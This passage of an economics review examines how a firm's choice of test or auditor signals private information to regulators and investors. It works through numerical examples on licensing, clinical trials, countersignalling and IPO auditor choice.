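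Safety often has more than two states, since a system might be sound, have a minor fault or have a dangerous one. *Signaling through Bayesian persuasion* (Hedlund, 2024) extends the analysis to any finite number of states. Single-crossing holds if fully revealing the state would lower the party's expected payoff, whatever belief it and the regulator shared beforehand. The square-root payoff meets this condition in the two-state case. When the condition holds, the hopeful type can separate by choosing more informative tests, and D1 selects the equilibria in which it does so with the smallest loss of expected payoff.

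These results rely heavily on very accurate tests being available. Suppose the best test in the square-root example is only 90% accurate. A doubtful party gets 0.63 if it imitates a hopeful one and the regulator takes it for one, and 0.55 if it does not imitate, so the hopeful party cannot prevent imitation. If half of all parties are hopeful, then in the outcome that survives D1, every hopeful party and about 69% of doubtful ones choose the 90% test. Seeing that choice raises the regulator's interim belief only from 50% to about 54%, so choosing the best available test reveals much less than the theorem would suggest.

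### The puzzle of a yes-or-no licence

A firm's payoff from a licence jumps at the licensing threshold rather than rising steadily with the regulator's belief that its system is safe. The payoff is zero below the threshold and the full value of the licence above it. If firms also know whether their own systems are safe, assuming full separation leads to a contradiction.

Suppose that half of all systems are safe and that the regulator licenses a system if it thinks the system is at least 80% likely to be safe. The only available test passes 80% of safe systems and 20% of unsafe ones, and it costs a firm 40% of the licence's value. If only safe firms took the test, taking it would prove a firm safe, and the regulator would license even those that failed. Unsafe firms would then take the test too, because they could guarantee themselves a licence by paying 40% of its value.

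Having every firm take the test doesn't work either. A pass would then raise the regulator's belief that a firm is safe to exactly 80%, and a fail would lower it to 20%, so only firms that passed would get licences. An unsafe firm would pay 40% of the licence's value for a 20% chance of getting it, so it would do better not to take the test.

The equilibrium lies between the two. All safe firms and one in sixteen unsafe firms take the test. The regulator licenses every firm that passes and a quarter of those that fail. The table shows the outcome for 800 safe firms and 800 unsafe ones.

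| What the regulator sees | Safe firms | Unsafe firms | Belief in safety | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No test | 0 | 750 | 0% | Refuse |
| Test taken, pass | 640 | 10 | 98.5% | License |
| Test taken, fail | 160 | 40 | 80% | License one in four |

To confirm that this is an equilibrium, each party's incentives need checking:

- A safe firm has an 80% chance of passing and a 20% chance of failing, and a fail still brings a licence a quarter of the time. Its total chance of a licence is 85%. After paying for the test, it is left with 45% of the licence's value, whereas it would get nothing without the test.
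- An unsafe firm has a 20% chance of passing, and an 80% chance of failing with a one-in-four chance of a licence after that. Its total chance is 40%, which is exactly what the test costs. It is indifferent between taking the test and staying away, so it is consistent for a few unsafe firms to take it and most not to.
- The regulator is 98.5% confident after a pass, so it licenses. After a fail it is exactly at its threshold and loses nothing by licensing some of these firms and refusing others. A firm that takes no test is certainly unsafe.

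The one-in-four figure is better understood as a firm's uncertainty about how the agency will treat a failed test, since real agencies do not decide these cases at random. A firm may be uncertain because, for example, officials differ in how readily they accept an explanation or allow an appeal.

The test result is useful because 50 unsafe firms imitate the safe ones. If none did, the regulator would ignore fails, and the threat of failing would deter nobody. With the 50 imitators, the regulator is 94% confident, before seeing the result, that a firm taking the test is safe. That is high enough for the choice of test to be strong evidence, but low enough for a fail to put the licence in doubt. The contradiction would not arise if the regulator could commit in advance to refusing every firm that fails.

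The game has another equilibrium in which nobody takes the test, because the regulator would treat anyone who did as unsafe. The intuitive criterion does not exclude this equilibrium. Both kinds of firm would gain from taking the test if the regulator then licensed everyone who took it, so an unexpected request could come from either. But safe firms pass more often, so they gain from the test whenever unsafe firms do, and also in cases where unsafe firms do not, such as when the regulator licenses only those that pass. D1 therefore requires the regulator to attribute the request to a safe firm, which rules out the equilibrium.

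As long as the test's price is above 20% of the licence's value, the ratio of imitators to safe firms depends only on the test's accuracy and the licensing threshold. At a price of 80%, there would still be one imitator for every sixteen safe firms. But an unsafe firm would take the test only if it had at least an 80% chance of a licence, so the regulator would have to license three-quarters of the firms that fail. The number of unsafe firms with a licence would double from 20 to 40. The regulator would be no worse off, because it would license four more safe firms for each extra unsafe one, and these balance at a threshold of 80%. The higher price would therefore be pure waste, leaving safe firms with 15% of the licence's value instead of 45%.

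The price deters unsafe firms only if it is higher than their chance of passing by luck, which is 20% here. At a price of 10%, they would take the test even if the regulator refused every firm that failed. All 1,600 firms would then take it, so the regulator would learn nothing from their choice.

The contradiction also disappears if firms are unsure about their own systems and even the most hopeful firm needs to pass a test to be approved, as Jiang assumes for drug trials. In the opening example, the two types of drug company gave their drugs a 70% and a 20% chance of being good, and the regulator licensed at 75%. Suppose each company can either take no test or take the searching test, which passes 90% of good drugs and 10% of bad ones and costs 40% of the licence's value. The hopeful company takes the test because its 66% chance of passing is above 40%, while the doubtful company, with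 a 26% chance, does not.

The regulator now learns the company's type from its choice of test and still has reason to act on the result. If a hopeful company fails, the regulator's belief in its drug falls from 70% to 21%, and the company gets no licence. The types separate completely at any price between 26% and 66% of the licence's value. Separation is harder in the earlier example because the decision is yes-or-no and the choice of test is enough to settle it.

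### Costly precision, chosen before or after learning one's type

In the licence example, firms can only take or decline a single test. In *Persuasive signalling*, Degan and Li (2015) let the evaluated party choose how precise its test will be, and more precise tests cost more. The party's private information is either favourable or unfavourable, and the regulator chooses between two actions, such as granting or refusing a licence.

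Degan and Li find that every plausible equilibrium involves some pooling. If the regulator would refuse without further evidence, or is exactly undecided, the only plausible equilibrium is semi-separating, as in the licence example. They also find that the precision parties choose in this equilibrium does not depend on how pessimistic the regulator was at the start.

The licence example has only one level of precision, but it shows why a safe firm's payoff may not depend on the regulator's starting belief. Suppose that only 20% of systems are safe instead of 50%, so that 1,600 firms include 320 safe ones and 1,280 unsafe ones. The regulator still has to be exactly 80% confident after a fail, which requires sixteen safe firms for every unsafe one among those that take the test, so twenty unsafe firms take it. The lower starting belief changes only the share of unsafe firms that imitate safe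 ones, which falls from one in sixteen to one in 64. The interim belief is still 94%, the regulator still licenses a quarter of fails, and a safe firm still keeps 45% of the licence's value.

An industry's poor reputation therefore need not prevent its safe firms from distinguishing themselves or make it more expensive for them to do so. In this equilibrium, a regulator also has no reason to treat a firm that took the test more harshly because the industry is worse. The regulator has already accounted for the larger number of unsafe firms, nearly all of which did not take the test.

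Degan and Li also compare a party that chooses its test after learning its type with one that must choose before. For example, a manufacturer might sign up to a testing programme before it has developed its product, or it might decide on a trial after seeing its own laboratory results. The regulator can infer something about the manufacturer's type from its choice of test only if the manufacturer already knew its type when it chose.

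They find that if the regulator is initially optimistic, the party is indifferent between choosing the test before and after learning its type. If the regulator is sufficiently pessimistic, the party prefers to choose after learning its type. If the regulator is neutral, either can be better for the party.

The same results hold in the licence example for both optimistic and pessimistic regulators. If more than 80% of systems are safe, every firm gets a licence without a test, whether it chooses before or after learning its type. If 20% are safe, a firm that chose the test before learning its type could pass and still raise the regulator's belief that its system is safe only to 50%. That is too low for a licence, so the firm would skip the test and get nothing. A firm that chooses after learning its type gets 45% of the licence's value if it is safe and nothing otherwise, or 9% on average.

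At a starting belief of 50%, a firm expects some gain from choosing before it learns its type, because a pass raises the belief to exactly the 80% threshold. The firm has a 50% chance of passing and pays 40% of the licence's value, so it expects to gain 10% of that value, less than the average of 22.5% it would get by choosing afterwards. The regulator also does better when firms choose afterwards, licensing 680 safe systems and 20 unsafe ones, compared with 640 safe and 160 unsafe when they choose before. At an 80% threshold, one unsafe licence does as much harm as four safe ones do good, so the harm and benefit of the licences granted under the earlier choice cancel out.

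A party can do better by choosing its test before it knows how safe it is, provided that slightly informative tests are available. A regulator who is almost undecided about approval needs only slightly favourable evidence, so an uninformed party can use a cheap, imprecise test that it has a fair chance of passing. A party that already has good news may have to pay for a much more precise test, because parties with bad news would imitate it if it chose a cheap one.

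### Signals accompanied by other evidence

A regulator usually has evidence that does not depend on the firm's choice of test, such as incident records, inspections and the performance of earlier products. Daley and Green (2014), in *Market signaling with grades*, study how such evidence affects costly signalling. In their model, a party chooses a costly signal, as workers choose education in Spence's model, and the receiver also sees a noisy "grade" correlated with the party's type.

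Stability-based refinements, a family that includes D1, rule out separating equilibria if the grade is informative enough relative to the difference in signalling costs between types. With two types, everyone pools if the receiver already thinks the better type is likely enough, and the types pool partially otherwise.

The rough reason is that in a separating equilibrium the signal already reveals the type, so the receiver ignores the grade and the better type gets no benefit from its good grades. If the better type spent slightly less on the signal, leaving the receiver in some doubt, the grade would matter, and it would usually help the better type and hurt the worse one. The better type therefore has more to gain from cutting back. Under a rule like D1, the receiver should then attribute a small cut to the better type, so separation breaks down, starting with that type.

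This result also resolves an old difficulty with Spence's model, in which able workers spend the same amount to distinguish themselves however rare the less able workers are. In Spence's example, able workers who get just enough education to distinguish themselves earn 2, spend 0.5 and keep 1.5. If 999 workers in every 1,000 are able and nobody studies, an employer who pays the average would pay 1.999. Almost everyone would be better off without education, yet the standard refinements still select the equilibrium in which the able workers pay for it. In Daley and Green's model, as the receiver's initial uncertainty disappears, the outcome approaches what would happen if the receiver knew the sender's type.

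Kellogg Insight's *The Surprising Importance of Grades* (2010), an article on an earlier version of the paper, gives the example of car warranties. Hyundai offered a much better warranty than Honda, although reviewers rated both companies' latest models similarly for reliability. Green's explanation was that Honda had the better reputation and so had less need to signal. A comparison of two carmakers is weak evidence, and their warranties could have differed for other reasons, such as repair costs or a newcomer's wish to win customers. But the example shows how a party with a better reputation could choose a weaker signal.

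A modest test is therefore less worrying to a regulator when the firm choosing it has a long, well-documented record than when the firm is a newcomer. The regulator would learn more from these choices by comparing firms with similar records than by comparing all firms at once.

Daley and Green's argument applies less strongly to the separation in Hedlund's model because the party signals by choosing the test that produces its grade. Hedlund's hopeful party is itself unsure whether its system is safe, so the result still matters after the regulator has learned the party's type. A more rigorous test also makes the result more informative, whereas more education in Daley and Green's model does not make the grade more accurate.

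Such evidence can also weaken the signal so much that the regulator ends up worse off. In *Informative tests in signaling environments*, Zik and Weksler (2022) consider a receiver who picks a test to accompany a sender's signal. The test provides information directly, but it also changes how the sender signals. How much the signal reveals depends on how informative the test's high grades are relative to its low ones. As a result, a receiver may prefer a test that is less informative in Blackwell's sense.

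The licence example can produce such a reversal through the price of the test. Suppose the test costs 22% of the licence's value, and the regulator replaces it with one at the same price that passes every safe system and 25% of unsafe ones. The new test is more informative, because a pass is as strong a sign of safety as before and a fail now proves that a system is unsafe. But an unsafe firm's 25% chance of getting the licence is now worth more than the test costs, so all 800 unsafe firms take the test, and 200 of them pass along with the 800 safe firms.

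If the regulator licenses every firm that passes, the harm from licensing unsafe systems equals the benefit from licensing safe ones. At the same price, only 50 unsafe firms would have taken the old test, and the regulator would have licensed 644 safe systems and 11 unsafe ones. The better test gives the regulator more information about each firm that takes it, but it removes the unsafe firms' reason not to take it.

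## When does a choice of test reveal nothing, or the opposite of what it seems to?

A regulator learns nothing from a choice that every firm makes, and every firm chose the improved test in the last example. Gill and Sgroi study a market where this always happens. In this market, a software company knows whether its new product is good or bad, pays nothing for a review, and sets its price after the review is published. A company with a bad product can make all the same choices as a company with a good one, also for free.

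If companies with good and bad products chose different reviewers, buyers could tell the products apart by that choice and would ignore the verdict. The company with the bad product would then copy the other's choice, as in the licence example. Except in degenerate cases where the company earns nothing, both types therefore pick the same reviewer, and buyers learn only from the verdict.

### What the result is worth when everyone pools

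Write τ for a test's toughness (the share of good products that fail) and κ for its expertise (the fixed gap between the two pass rates). Good products then pass with probability 1 − τ and bad ones with probability 1 − τ − κ, so τ can be anything from 0 to 1 − κ. If a buyer starts with belief π that the product is good, the posteriors are:

> after a pass: (1 − τ)π / [(1 − τ)π + (1 − τ − κ)(1 − π)]
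>
> after a fail: τπ / [τπ + (τ + κ)(1 − π)]

Both formulas apply Bayes' rule to the published pass rates. Neither includes a term for the choice of test, because under pooling that choice has a likelihood ratio of 1.

This example uses an expertise of 0.5 and a starting belief of 0.5 that the product is good. The toughest test passes half of the good products and none of the bad ones, so a pass raises the belief to 1 and a fail lowers it to 0.33. The softest test passes every good product and half of the bad ones, so a pass raises the belief only to 0.67 and a fail lowers it to 0.

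The company always submits to some test. On average, a test makes a good product look better, so a company with a good product wants to be tested, and a company with a bad product must also be tested or reveal that its product is bad. Many pooling outcomes, in which both types of company choose the same test, are possible. Gill and Sgroi concentrate on those that the company with the good product prefers, and that company always chooses one of the two extremes of rigour.

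The table shows why in a simple case where all buyers share the same belief and the company sets its price equal to that belief after the verdict. The figures are the average price of a good product, as a percentage of what buyers would pay if they were sure it was good. Expertise is again 0.5, and the test in the middle passes 75% of good products and 25% of bad ones.

| Buyers' starting belief | No test | Softest test | Middle test | Toughest test |
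|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 30.0 | 46.2 | 45.3 | 58.8 |
| 50% | 50.0 | 66.7 | 62.5 | 66.7 |
| 70% | 70.0 | 82.4 | 76.6 | 76.9 |

As a test gets tougher, a pass becomes more convincing at an increasing rate, and the company can raise its price accordingly. After a fail, it can cut the price and still sell. Because the company can adjust its price either way, the toughest and easiest tests are more profitable than those in between, even if it can choose only from a short list of reviewers.

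Whether the toughest or the softest test is best depends on what buyers already know. If they can largely judge the product for themselves, a good product gains little from passing a very tough test, and the softest test is best. If they can judge very little, the toughest test is best when they initially put the chance that the product is good below 50%, and the softest is best when they put it above.

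Gill and Sgroi illustrate this with two Microsoft launches. The company gave an early preview of Windows 7, a familiar kind of product, to a blogger known for liking Microsoft's work. For the PC version of *Halo*, which another studio had converted, it invited GameSpy, a site that had listed the original game among the 25 most overrated ever. Both cases fit the model, but they do not test it because Gill and Sgroi chose them as illustrations.

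Taking a tough test can look like a sign of poor quality when products of different kinds are compared. Suppose that 30% of products in a new category are good, compared with 70% in a familiar one, and that buyers can't judge either kind for themselves. All the new products take the toughest test and all the familiar ones take the softest. Across the two categories, products that took the toughest test are worse on average. But every product within a category takes the same test, so an observer who already knows the category learns nothing more about a product's quality from the choice of test.

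When a safety regulator can only grant or refuse a licence, the firm has no price to adjust, and the argument for choosing an extreme test no longer holds. Suppose that the regulator initially sees a 50% chance that the system is good, grants a licence if that chance reaches 75%, and faces tests with an expertise of 0.5. A good firm wants the softest test on which a pass still earns the licence, which is the middle test in the table. If the regulator raised its threshold to 90%, the firm would move to a test that passes 56% of good systems and 6% of bad ones. The toughness of the chosen test then reflects the regulator's own standard, so the regulator learns nothing about the firm from it. Gill and Sgroi report that the best choice in their earlier model with fixed prices was also moderate, a very mildly tough test.

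### The inscrutability principle

A party without private information reveals nothing by its choice of test. Lipnowski, Ravid and Shishkin (2024), in *Perfect Bayesian Persuasion*, build this into their definition of equilibrium, so that even an unexpected test leaves the receiver's belief unchanged until the result arrives. A party with private information could reveal something by its choice, but a general argument shows that in many models it never needs to.

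The argument, which Roger Myerson called inscrutability, comes from his 1983 work on informed principals, who design the rules of a game while knowing something the other players do not. Suppose that parties with different private information, or "types", would choose different tests. A single combined test can replace these by taking account of the party's type and then running the test that type would have chosen. If every type picks the combined test, the choice reveals nothing, but the test's report contains everything that the separate choices and results would have revealed.

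The licence example in which all 800 safe firms and 50 of the 800 unsafe ones took a test shows how this works. Every firm could instead join a single scheme that reports one of three outcomes.

| Report | Share of safe systems | Share of unsafe systems | Regulator's belief in safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not examined | 0% | 93.75% | 0% |
| Examined, pass | 80% | 1.25% | 98.5% |
| Examined, fail | 20% | 5% | 80% |

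Beliefs are the same as before. Joining the scheme carries no information, and "not examined" is now a result instead of a choice. The example reproduces the original test's information but not its price, which kept most unsafe firms away. The models that rely on the principle assume tests are free.

*Interim Bayesian Persuasion* (Perez-Richet, 2014) studies a party that knows whether its type is high or low and seeks validation from a receiver who wants to validate only high types. *Informed Information Design* (Koessler and Skreta, 2022) extends the analysis to any finite number of states, actions and receivers. In its main model, the party knows the state, so a test of the state is also a test of what the party knows.

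These models differ from Hedlund's in their assumption about whether the test's result can depend directly on the party's type. In Koessler and Skreta's model it can, even in the version where the party is only partly informed. In Hedlund's model, as in Jiang's, the result can depend only on the state, so no trial can report a company's animal data. If a hopeful company chooses one trial and a doubtful company another, no single trial can give both companies the prospects they had under their separate trials, and the choice conveys information that the result can't.

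The party's private knowledge can still affect the regulator under pooling. Koessler and Skreta modify Kamenica and Gentzkow's prosecutor example so that the prosecutor knows whether the defendant is guilty. In one version, the judge acquits if the probability of guilt is below one third, gives 20 years if it is at least one third but below two thirds, and gives 30 years if it is two thirds or higher. The prosecutor wants the longest sentence he can get.

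Suppose one defendant in six is guilty. An uninformed prosecutor would choose an investigation that implicates every guilty defendant and 40% of innocent ones. Half of all defendants would then get 20 years, an average of 10 years across all defendants. If a stricter investigation implicated only 10% of innocent defendants, a quarter of all defendants would get 30 years, an average of 7.5.

A prosecutor who knows that the defendant is guilty prefers the stricter investigation, because it brings a sentence of 30 years instead of 20. One who knows that the defendant is innocent prefers the looser investigation, because it brings an average of 8 years instead of 3, but asking for it would reveal that the defendant is innocent. In the outcome that Koessler and Skreta favour, both choose the stricter investigation. The judge learns nothing from the choice, but she gets better evidence than an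 uninformed prosecutor would have given her.

That outcome is one of many equilibria. The judge could treat any unexpected investigation as a sign of innocence, and this belief can support even an equilibrium in which no investigation reveals anything. Koessler and Skreta rule out an equilibrium if some types would do better by switching to another test, under a belief that only types who gain from the switch would make it.

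The inscrutability principle also does not protect a party that chooses its test carelessly. Paris School of Economics' *Informed persuasion* (2021), a summary of the same research, gives the example of a drug company that knows of side effects and designs a trial that focuses on other things. Consumers could infer the side effects from the design. The company's choice reveals nothing only if companies whose drugs lack those side effects choose the same design, and those companies may have good reason to test for them.

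### When good and bad news cost different amounts

In Jiang's model, the inscrutability principle no longer applies once tests cost money, and the choice of test can again reveal the type. Whether it does depends on whether favourable or unfavourable evidence costs more. In a clinical trial, unfavourable evidence is expensive because the company has to pay for existing drugs to treat any patient who does not recover. For an entrepreneur building a prototype, favourable evidence may cost more if the engineers earn a bonus for each feature that works.

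Jiang derives the cost of a test from a company that gathers evidence piece by piece and stops when it has enough in either direction. If μ is the company's own probability that its drug is good, the expected cost is:

> cost = C_g × μ × D_g + C_b × (1 − μ) × D_b

D_g measures how much evidence the test has to gather if the drug is good, and D_b how much if it is bad. Each is a Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how easily data can distinguish two hypotheses, and depends only on the two pass rates. C_g and C_b are the costs per unit of evidence in the two cases. A good drug produces mostly good news, so Jiang calls C_g the cost of good news and C_b the cost of bad news.

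The middling test from the opening example passes 70% of good drugs and 30% of bad ones, so D_g and D_b are both 0.34. The searching test passes 90% of good drugs and 10% of bad ones, so both are 1.76, and it needs about five times as much evidence. The next table applies the formula to the hopeful company, which is 70% confident in its drug, and the doubtful one, which is 20% confident, assuming that a pass earns a licence. The more expensive kind of news has a price of 0.4 and the cheaper kind 0.02. All figures in the table are percentages of the licence's value.

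| Price of evidence | Searching test costs the hopeful company | Searching test costs the doubtful company | Hopeful company's gain from moving to it from the middling test | Doubtful company's gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Free | 0 | 0 | +8 | −12 |
| Bad news dearer | 24 | 57 | −11 | −58 |
| Good news dearer | 50 | 17 | −33 | −26 |

If bad news costs more than good news, the price of the test makes the doubtful company more reluctant, because it expects more bad news. If good news costs more, the hopeful company expects to pay more. In the last row, this outweighs its better chance of passing, so the safer company loses more from the more rigorous test and single-crossing fails.

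In Jiang's model, this happens only when good news costs much more than bad news. The lower the costs are overall, the larger the ratio between them must be before the signal breaks down. By his formula, single-crossing fails when C_g is about six times C_b if C_b is 10% of the licence's value, and about 27 times C_b if C_b is 1%.

A safety test can cost more when the product fails, because the failure may cause a crash or an injury. But an endurance test that stops when a component breaks costs more when the component is sound, because the test runs to the end. A manufacturer that is confident in its components may therefore hesitate over a long endurance test because of its cost, not because of doubts about safety.

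### A separating choice that looks backwards

Jiang finds a unique equilibrium outcome under the D1 criterion if good news is not too costly compared with bad news. If evidence costs little enough for every type to run an informative test, each type chooses a different one. Every type except the lowest chooses a more informative test than it would if the regulator knew its type, to deter the type below from imitating it.

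This comparison is between what a company does when its type is private and what the same company would do if its type were public. It does not imply that hopeful companies choose more rigorous tests than doubtful ones, and they may choose less rigorous ones. The regulator licenses at 75%, so a company it knows to be 70% hopeful needs only a little more evidence, while one it knows to be at 20% needs much more.

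The contrast is sharpest when evidence costs almost nothing. Both companies then choose tests that pass nearly every good drug, but the hopeful company's test also passes about 78% of bad drugs, while the doubtful company's passes only about 8%. With either test, a pass makes the regulator exactly 75% confident that the drug is good, and a fail shows almost conclusively that it is bad. A regulator that took the stricter-looking test as a sign of a better company would have it backwards, because the doubtful company chooses that test.

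A cost that the pass rates don't show stops the doubtful company from choosing the laxer test. Copying the hopeful company would raise the doubtful company's chance of a licence from 27% to 82%, so the hopeful company's test has to cost an imitator at least 55% of the licence's value. To make it cost that much, the hopeful company designs its test to be so unlikely to fail a good drug that a fail is practically proof of a bad one. Gathering that much evidence is expensive mainly when the drug is bad, so the test costs the doubtful company about 56% of the licence's value and the hopeful company about 21%.

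In this limiting case, the hopeful company ends up with 72.5% of the licence's value, the same as it would get from the doubtful company's test. It gains nothing overall from being recognised, because deterring imitation cancels the benefit. The calculation assumes tests that almost never fail a good drug, and few real trials come close to that.

If tests are free, no such deterrent exists, and all types choose the same test, which passes every good drug and as many bad ones as the regulator will tolerate. With four hopeful companies to every doubtful one, D1 allows any test that passes between 8% and 50% of bad drugs. The hopeful company cannot prove itself by offering a test that passes more good drugs, because the common test already passes them all. Adding even a tiny cost therefore lets the regulator learn a company's type exactly from its choice of test, which reveals nothing when tests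 are free. This result depends on the regulator making a yes-or-no decision. In Hedlund's model, where the payoff rises steadily with the regulator's belief, types separate even when tests are free.

### When the regulator learns less than from an uninformed party

If good news costs much more than bad news, Jiang's model can have many equilibria that survive the D1 refinement. In some, all types choose the same test, while in others only a group of neighbouring types do, and each of the rest chooses its own test. If evidence is expensive enough, all types may run no informative test.

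When both types of company choose the same test, a hopeful company would normally set itself apart by offering a slightly more rigorous test that only a hopeful company could want. Here, some shared tests survive because a small change attracts both types. A large change might attract only the hopeful company, but the shared test still survives if the new test would not persuade the regulator even when the regulator was sure the company was hopeful.

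In some pooling equilibria, all companies choose the same test, and it is less informative than the one a company with no private information would choose. The regulator then learns nothing from the choice and less than it might have from the result. In the prototype example, a confident entrepreneur with private knowledge of the technology may show the investor a less complete prototype than an entrepreneur who knows no more than the investor does.

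The regulator's gain or loss also depends on its licensing rule. If it licenses at exactly the belief where it is indifferent, a pass in Jiang's separating equilibrium leaves it indifferent, so the extra information does not make it better off. It benefits if it can commit to a higher standard, as drug law may require. Jiang finds that, under such a standard, private information helps the regulator when bad news costs more to produce than good news, and can hurt it when good news costs much more. He therefore suggests that private knowledge before a clinical trial may benefit the public, while an investor should ask outside experts about a start-up's technology.

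### Countersignalling

The choice can also mislead because the regulator has other information about the firm. A good reputation can be enough to remove the signal. Figueroa and Guadalupi find that good and bad firms choose different tests when the market expects low quality. When it expects high quality, a better opinion helps the bad firm more than the good one, and the only equilibrium has both choosing the same test, of intermediate informativeness. Their earlier paper, *Testing the sender* (2021), finds similarly that if an employer already expects a job applicant to be a good fit, poorly suited applicants would copy any effort that well-suited ones made to impress, so the employer learns only from its own tests.

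In countersignalling, the best types skip a demanding signal because they can rely on other evidence of their quality. Feltovich, Harbaugh and To described the pattern in *Too Cool for School?* (2002), and Chung and Eső wrote about it in 2013. An invented example with three kinds of firm shows how it works.

Suppose there are 1,000 excellent firms, 1,000 adequate ones and 1,000 poor ones, with true safety scores of 100, 70 and 0. The regulator gives each firm a rating equal to its expected score, and firms with higher ratings face fewer inspections. The regulator can see each firm's incident record, which is clean for 95% of excellent firms, 50% of adequate ones and 5% of poor ones. Firms can also take a voluntary test, but taking it is as bad for them as losing 10 rating points. Excellent and adequate firms always pass, and poor ones pass 10% of the time.

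In one equilibrium, only the adequate firms take the test:

| What the regulator sees | Excellent firms | Adequate firms | Poor firms | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test passed | 0 | 1,000 | 0 | 70 |
| No test, clean record | 950 | 0 | 50 | 95 |
| No test, blemished record | 50 | 0 | 950 | 5 |

An adequate firm takes the test because doing so nets it 60 points, while skipping it would give an even chance of a rating of 95 or 5, an average of 50. An excellent firm skips the test because taking it would make the firm look merely adequate, and it can expect about 90 without the test, since its record will probably be clean. A poor firm also skips the test because it would usually fail.

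Firms that take the test are better on average than those that skip it, with a score of 70 against 50. But among firms with clean records, those that skip it are better, at 95 against 70. A regulator that gave credit for the test without looking at the record would rate its best firms lower.

The same numbers also allow a second equilibrium, in which excellent firms take the test too and the regulator regards any firm that skips it as poor. Even an excellent firm with a clean record then has to take it. Skipping the test can therefore signal that a firm is excellent or that it is poor, depending on the industry's convention.

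Countersignalling is weaker where accidents are rare. If 95% of poor firms also had clean records, an excellent firm's record would not reliably distinguish it from them. The regulator would rate an untested firm with a clean record at only 50, so the excellent firm would do better to take the test.

### Preferences that cross twice

Single-crossing rules out a safer party that wants more rigour up to a point but then loses interest sooner than a riskier one. *Signaling Under Double-Crossing Preferences* (Chen, Ishida and Suen, 2022) studies signalling games in which two types' indifference curves cross twice, so a stronger signal can appeal more to the better type over one range and more to the worse type over another.

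Jiang shows that a choice of test can produce such preferences under a second common measure of cost, based on Shannon entropy, which sets a test's cost by the expected reduction in the party's own uncertainty. Among less informative tests, safer types have a stronger preference for information, as single-crossing requires. Among very informative tests, the order can reverse. D1 may then select an equilibrium in which types pool in pairs, with at most two types choosing each test. A regulator could narrow the type down to two possibilities from the choice of test, but would have to rely on the test's result to distinguish between them. Under Jiang's main cost formula, indifference curves can cross up to three times when good news is much more costly.

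The table sets out what a choice of test reveals under different assumptions.

| Assumptions | What the choice reveals | Where the result comes from |
|---|---|---|
| The party knows no more than the regulator | Nothing | Kamenica and Gentzkow; Lipnowski and colleagues |
| The party knows its quality, tests are free, and a bad firm can copy a good one | Nothing | Gill and Sgroi |
| Tests are free and their results can depend on everything the party knows | Nothing that a pooled test could not report instead | Koessler and Skreta |
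| The party is partly informed, tests are free, and its payoff rises steadily with belief | The type, unless all types choose a perfect test | Hedlund |
| The party is partly informed, tests are free, and the decision is yes or no | Nothing | Jiang |
| Tests are costly, the decision is yes or no, and good news is not too much dearer than bad | The type of any party that runs an informative test, though the hopeful one's test may look laxer | Jiang |
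| The same, but good news is much dearer | Sometimes part of the type, sometimes nothing | Jiang |
| The market already expects high quality | Nothing | Figueroa and Guadalupi |
| Other evidence separates the best firms from the worst | Skipping a test can mark the best firms or the worst, depending on their records | Feltovich, Harbaugh and To |

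## What do data from audits and certification show?

Much of the evidence on choosing a test comes from initial public offerings (IPOs), in which companies sell shares to the public for the first time. The owners know more about the company than investors do, and they choose its auditor. They can hire a local accounting firm or one of the large international firms (eight in the 1980s, four now). Investors see the auditor's name and the audited accounts before they decide what to pay.

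In this research, a large auditor stands in for a rigorous test, because large auditors are supposed to have better methods and more reputation to lose. None of the studies below covers firms choosing between a lenient and a rigorous safety test, so the evidence applies to safety regulation only by analogy.

### Two models of the choice of auditor

Companies preparing to sell shares nationally often replace a local auditor with a national one, reportedly because their underwriters (the banks that sell the shares) tell them that the switch will raise the share price. Titman and Trueman (1984) offer a theoretical basis for this advice in *The Informational Impact of Auditor Choice*. Under conditions they consider plausible, owners of more valuable companies choose better audits, and investors who understand this pay more for shares in companies with better audits. They published the theory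 in a journal as *Information quality and the valuation of new issues* (1986).

As with the earlier drug trials, a more accurate audit favours a hopeful owner over a doubtful one. An invented example shows how much more the better auditor would have to charge to keep doubtful owners away. A company is worth either £20 million or £10 million, and investors think both values are equally likely. A hopeful owner privately puts the chance of the higher value at 70%, while a doubtful owner puts it at 30%. The local auditor's report is right 60% of the time, and the national auditor's is right 80% of the time.

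If investors took hiring the national auditor as proof that an owner was hopeful, a doubtful owner who hired it could expect £15.7 million instead of £13 million. To deter the doubtful owner, the national auditor would have to charge about £2.7 million more than the local one, which is implausible for a company of this size. If the national auditor were right 95% of the time, an extra £0.9 million would be enough. Auditors who differ only modestly in accuracy and price are therefore unlikely to separate the two kinds of owner completely.

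Datar, Feltham and Hughes (1991), in *The role of audits and audit quality in valuing new issues*, add a second signal, the share of the company that the owner keeps. A cautious owner would rather sell shares to spread the risk, but is more willing to keep them if they know the shares are valuable. In this model, investors learn part of what the owner knows from the choice of auditor and the audit report, and the rest from the share the owner keeps.

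The two signals can replace each other, and the model predicts when they will. Suppose an owner has private good news worth £1 million to the company's value, and that the risk of holding a fraction *s* of the shares costs the owner *k* × *s*². The cheapest way to prove the news by retaining shares alone is then to keep the fraction that solves:

> value of the news = 2*k* × [−ln(1 − *s*) − *s*]

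The table applies this simplified version of the argument to two companies, one with a steady business (*k* = £1 million) and one whose future is much harder to predict (*k* = £4 million). A better auditor is assumed to verify half of the news, leaving the owner to prove the other half.

| Company | Shares kept without the better auditor | Cost of the risk | Shares kept with the better auditor | Cost of the risk | Saving |
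|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steady | 70% | £0.49m | 55% | £0.30m | £0.18m |
| Hard to predict | 42% | £0.71m | 31% | £0.39m | £0.31m |

If the better auditor charges an extra £250,000, only the owner of the unpredictable company will pay it. The two owners have equally good news, so the choice of auditor doesn't indicate which company is better.

Economists summarise this prediction as "riskier firms choose better auditors". Risk here means uncertainty about what the company is worth. A company with equal chances of being worth nothing or £200 million is riskier in this sense than one certain to be worth £100 million, but its average value is the same. The summary is easy to misread in a discussion of safety, because a regulator who calls a firm risky usually means that its system is likely to be unsafe.

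A firm's uncertainty about its system is different from the danger the system poses, even when the system can only be safe or unsafe. Uncertainty is greatest when the chance of safety is 50%. A firm whose system has a 5% chance of being safe is as certain about it as a firm whose system has a 95% chance, although the first system is far more dangerous.

### Evidence from new listings

One model can be tested by checking whether better companies hire better auditors, and the other by checking whether less predictable companies do. Firth and Smith (1995), in *Auditor quality, corporate risk, and the valuation of new issues*, tested predictions from the model of Datar and colleagues on companies that were listing on a stock exchange for the first time. Riskier companies were more likely to use a Big Eight auditor, and companies that used one had higher market valuations when they listed.

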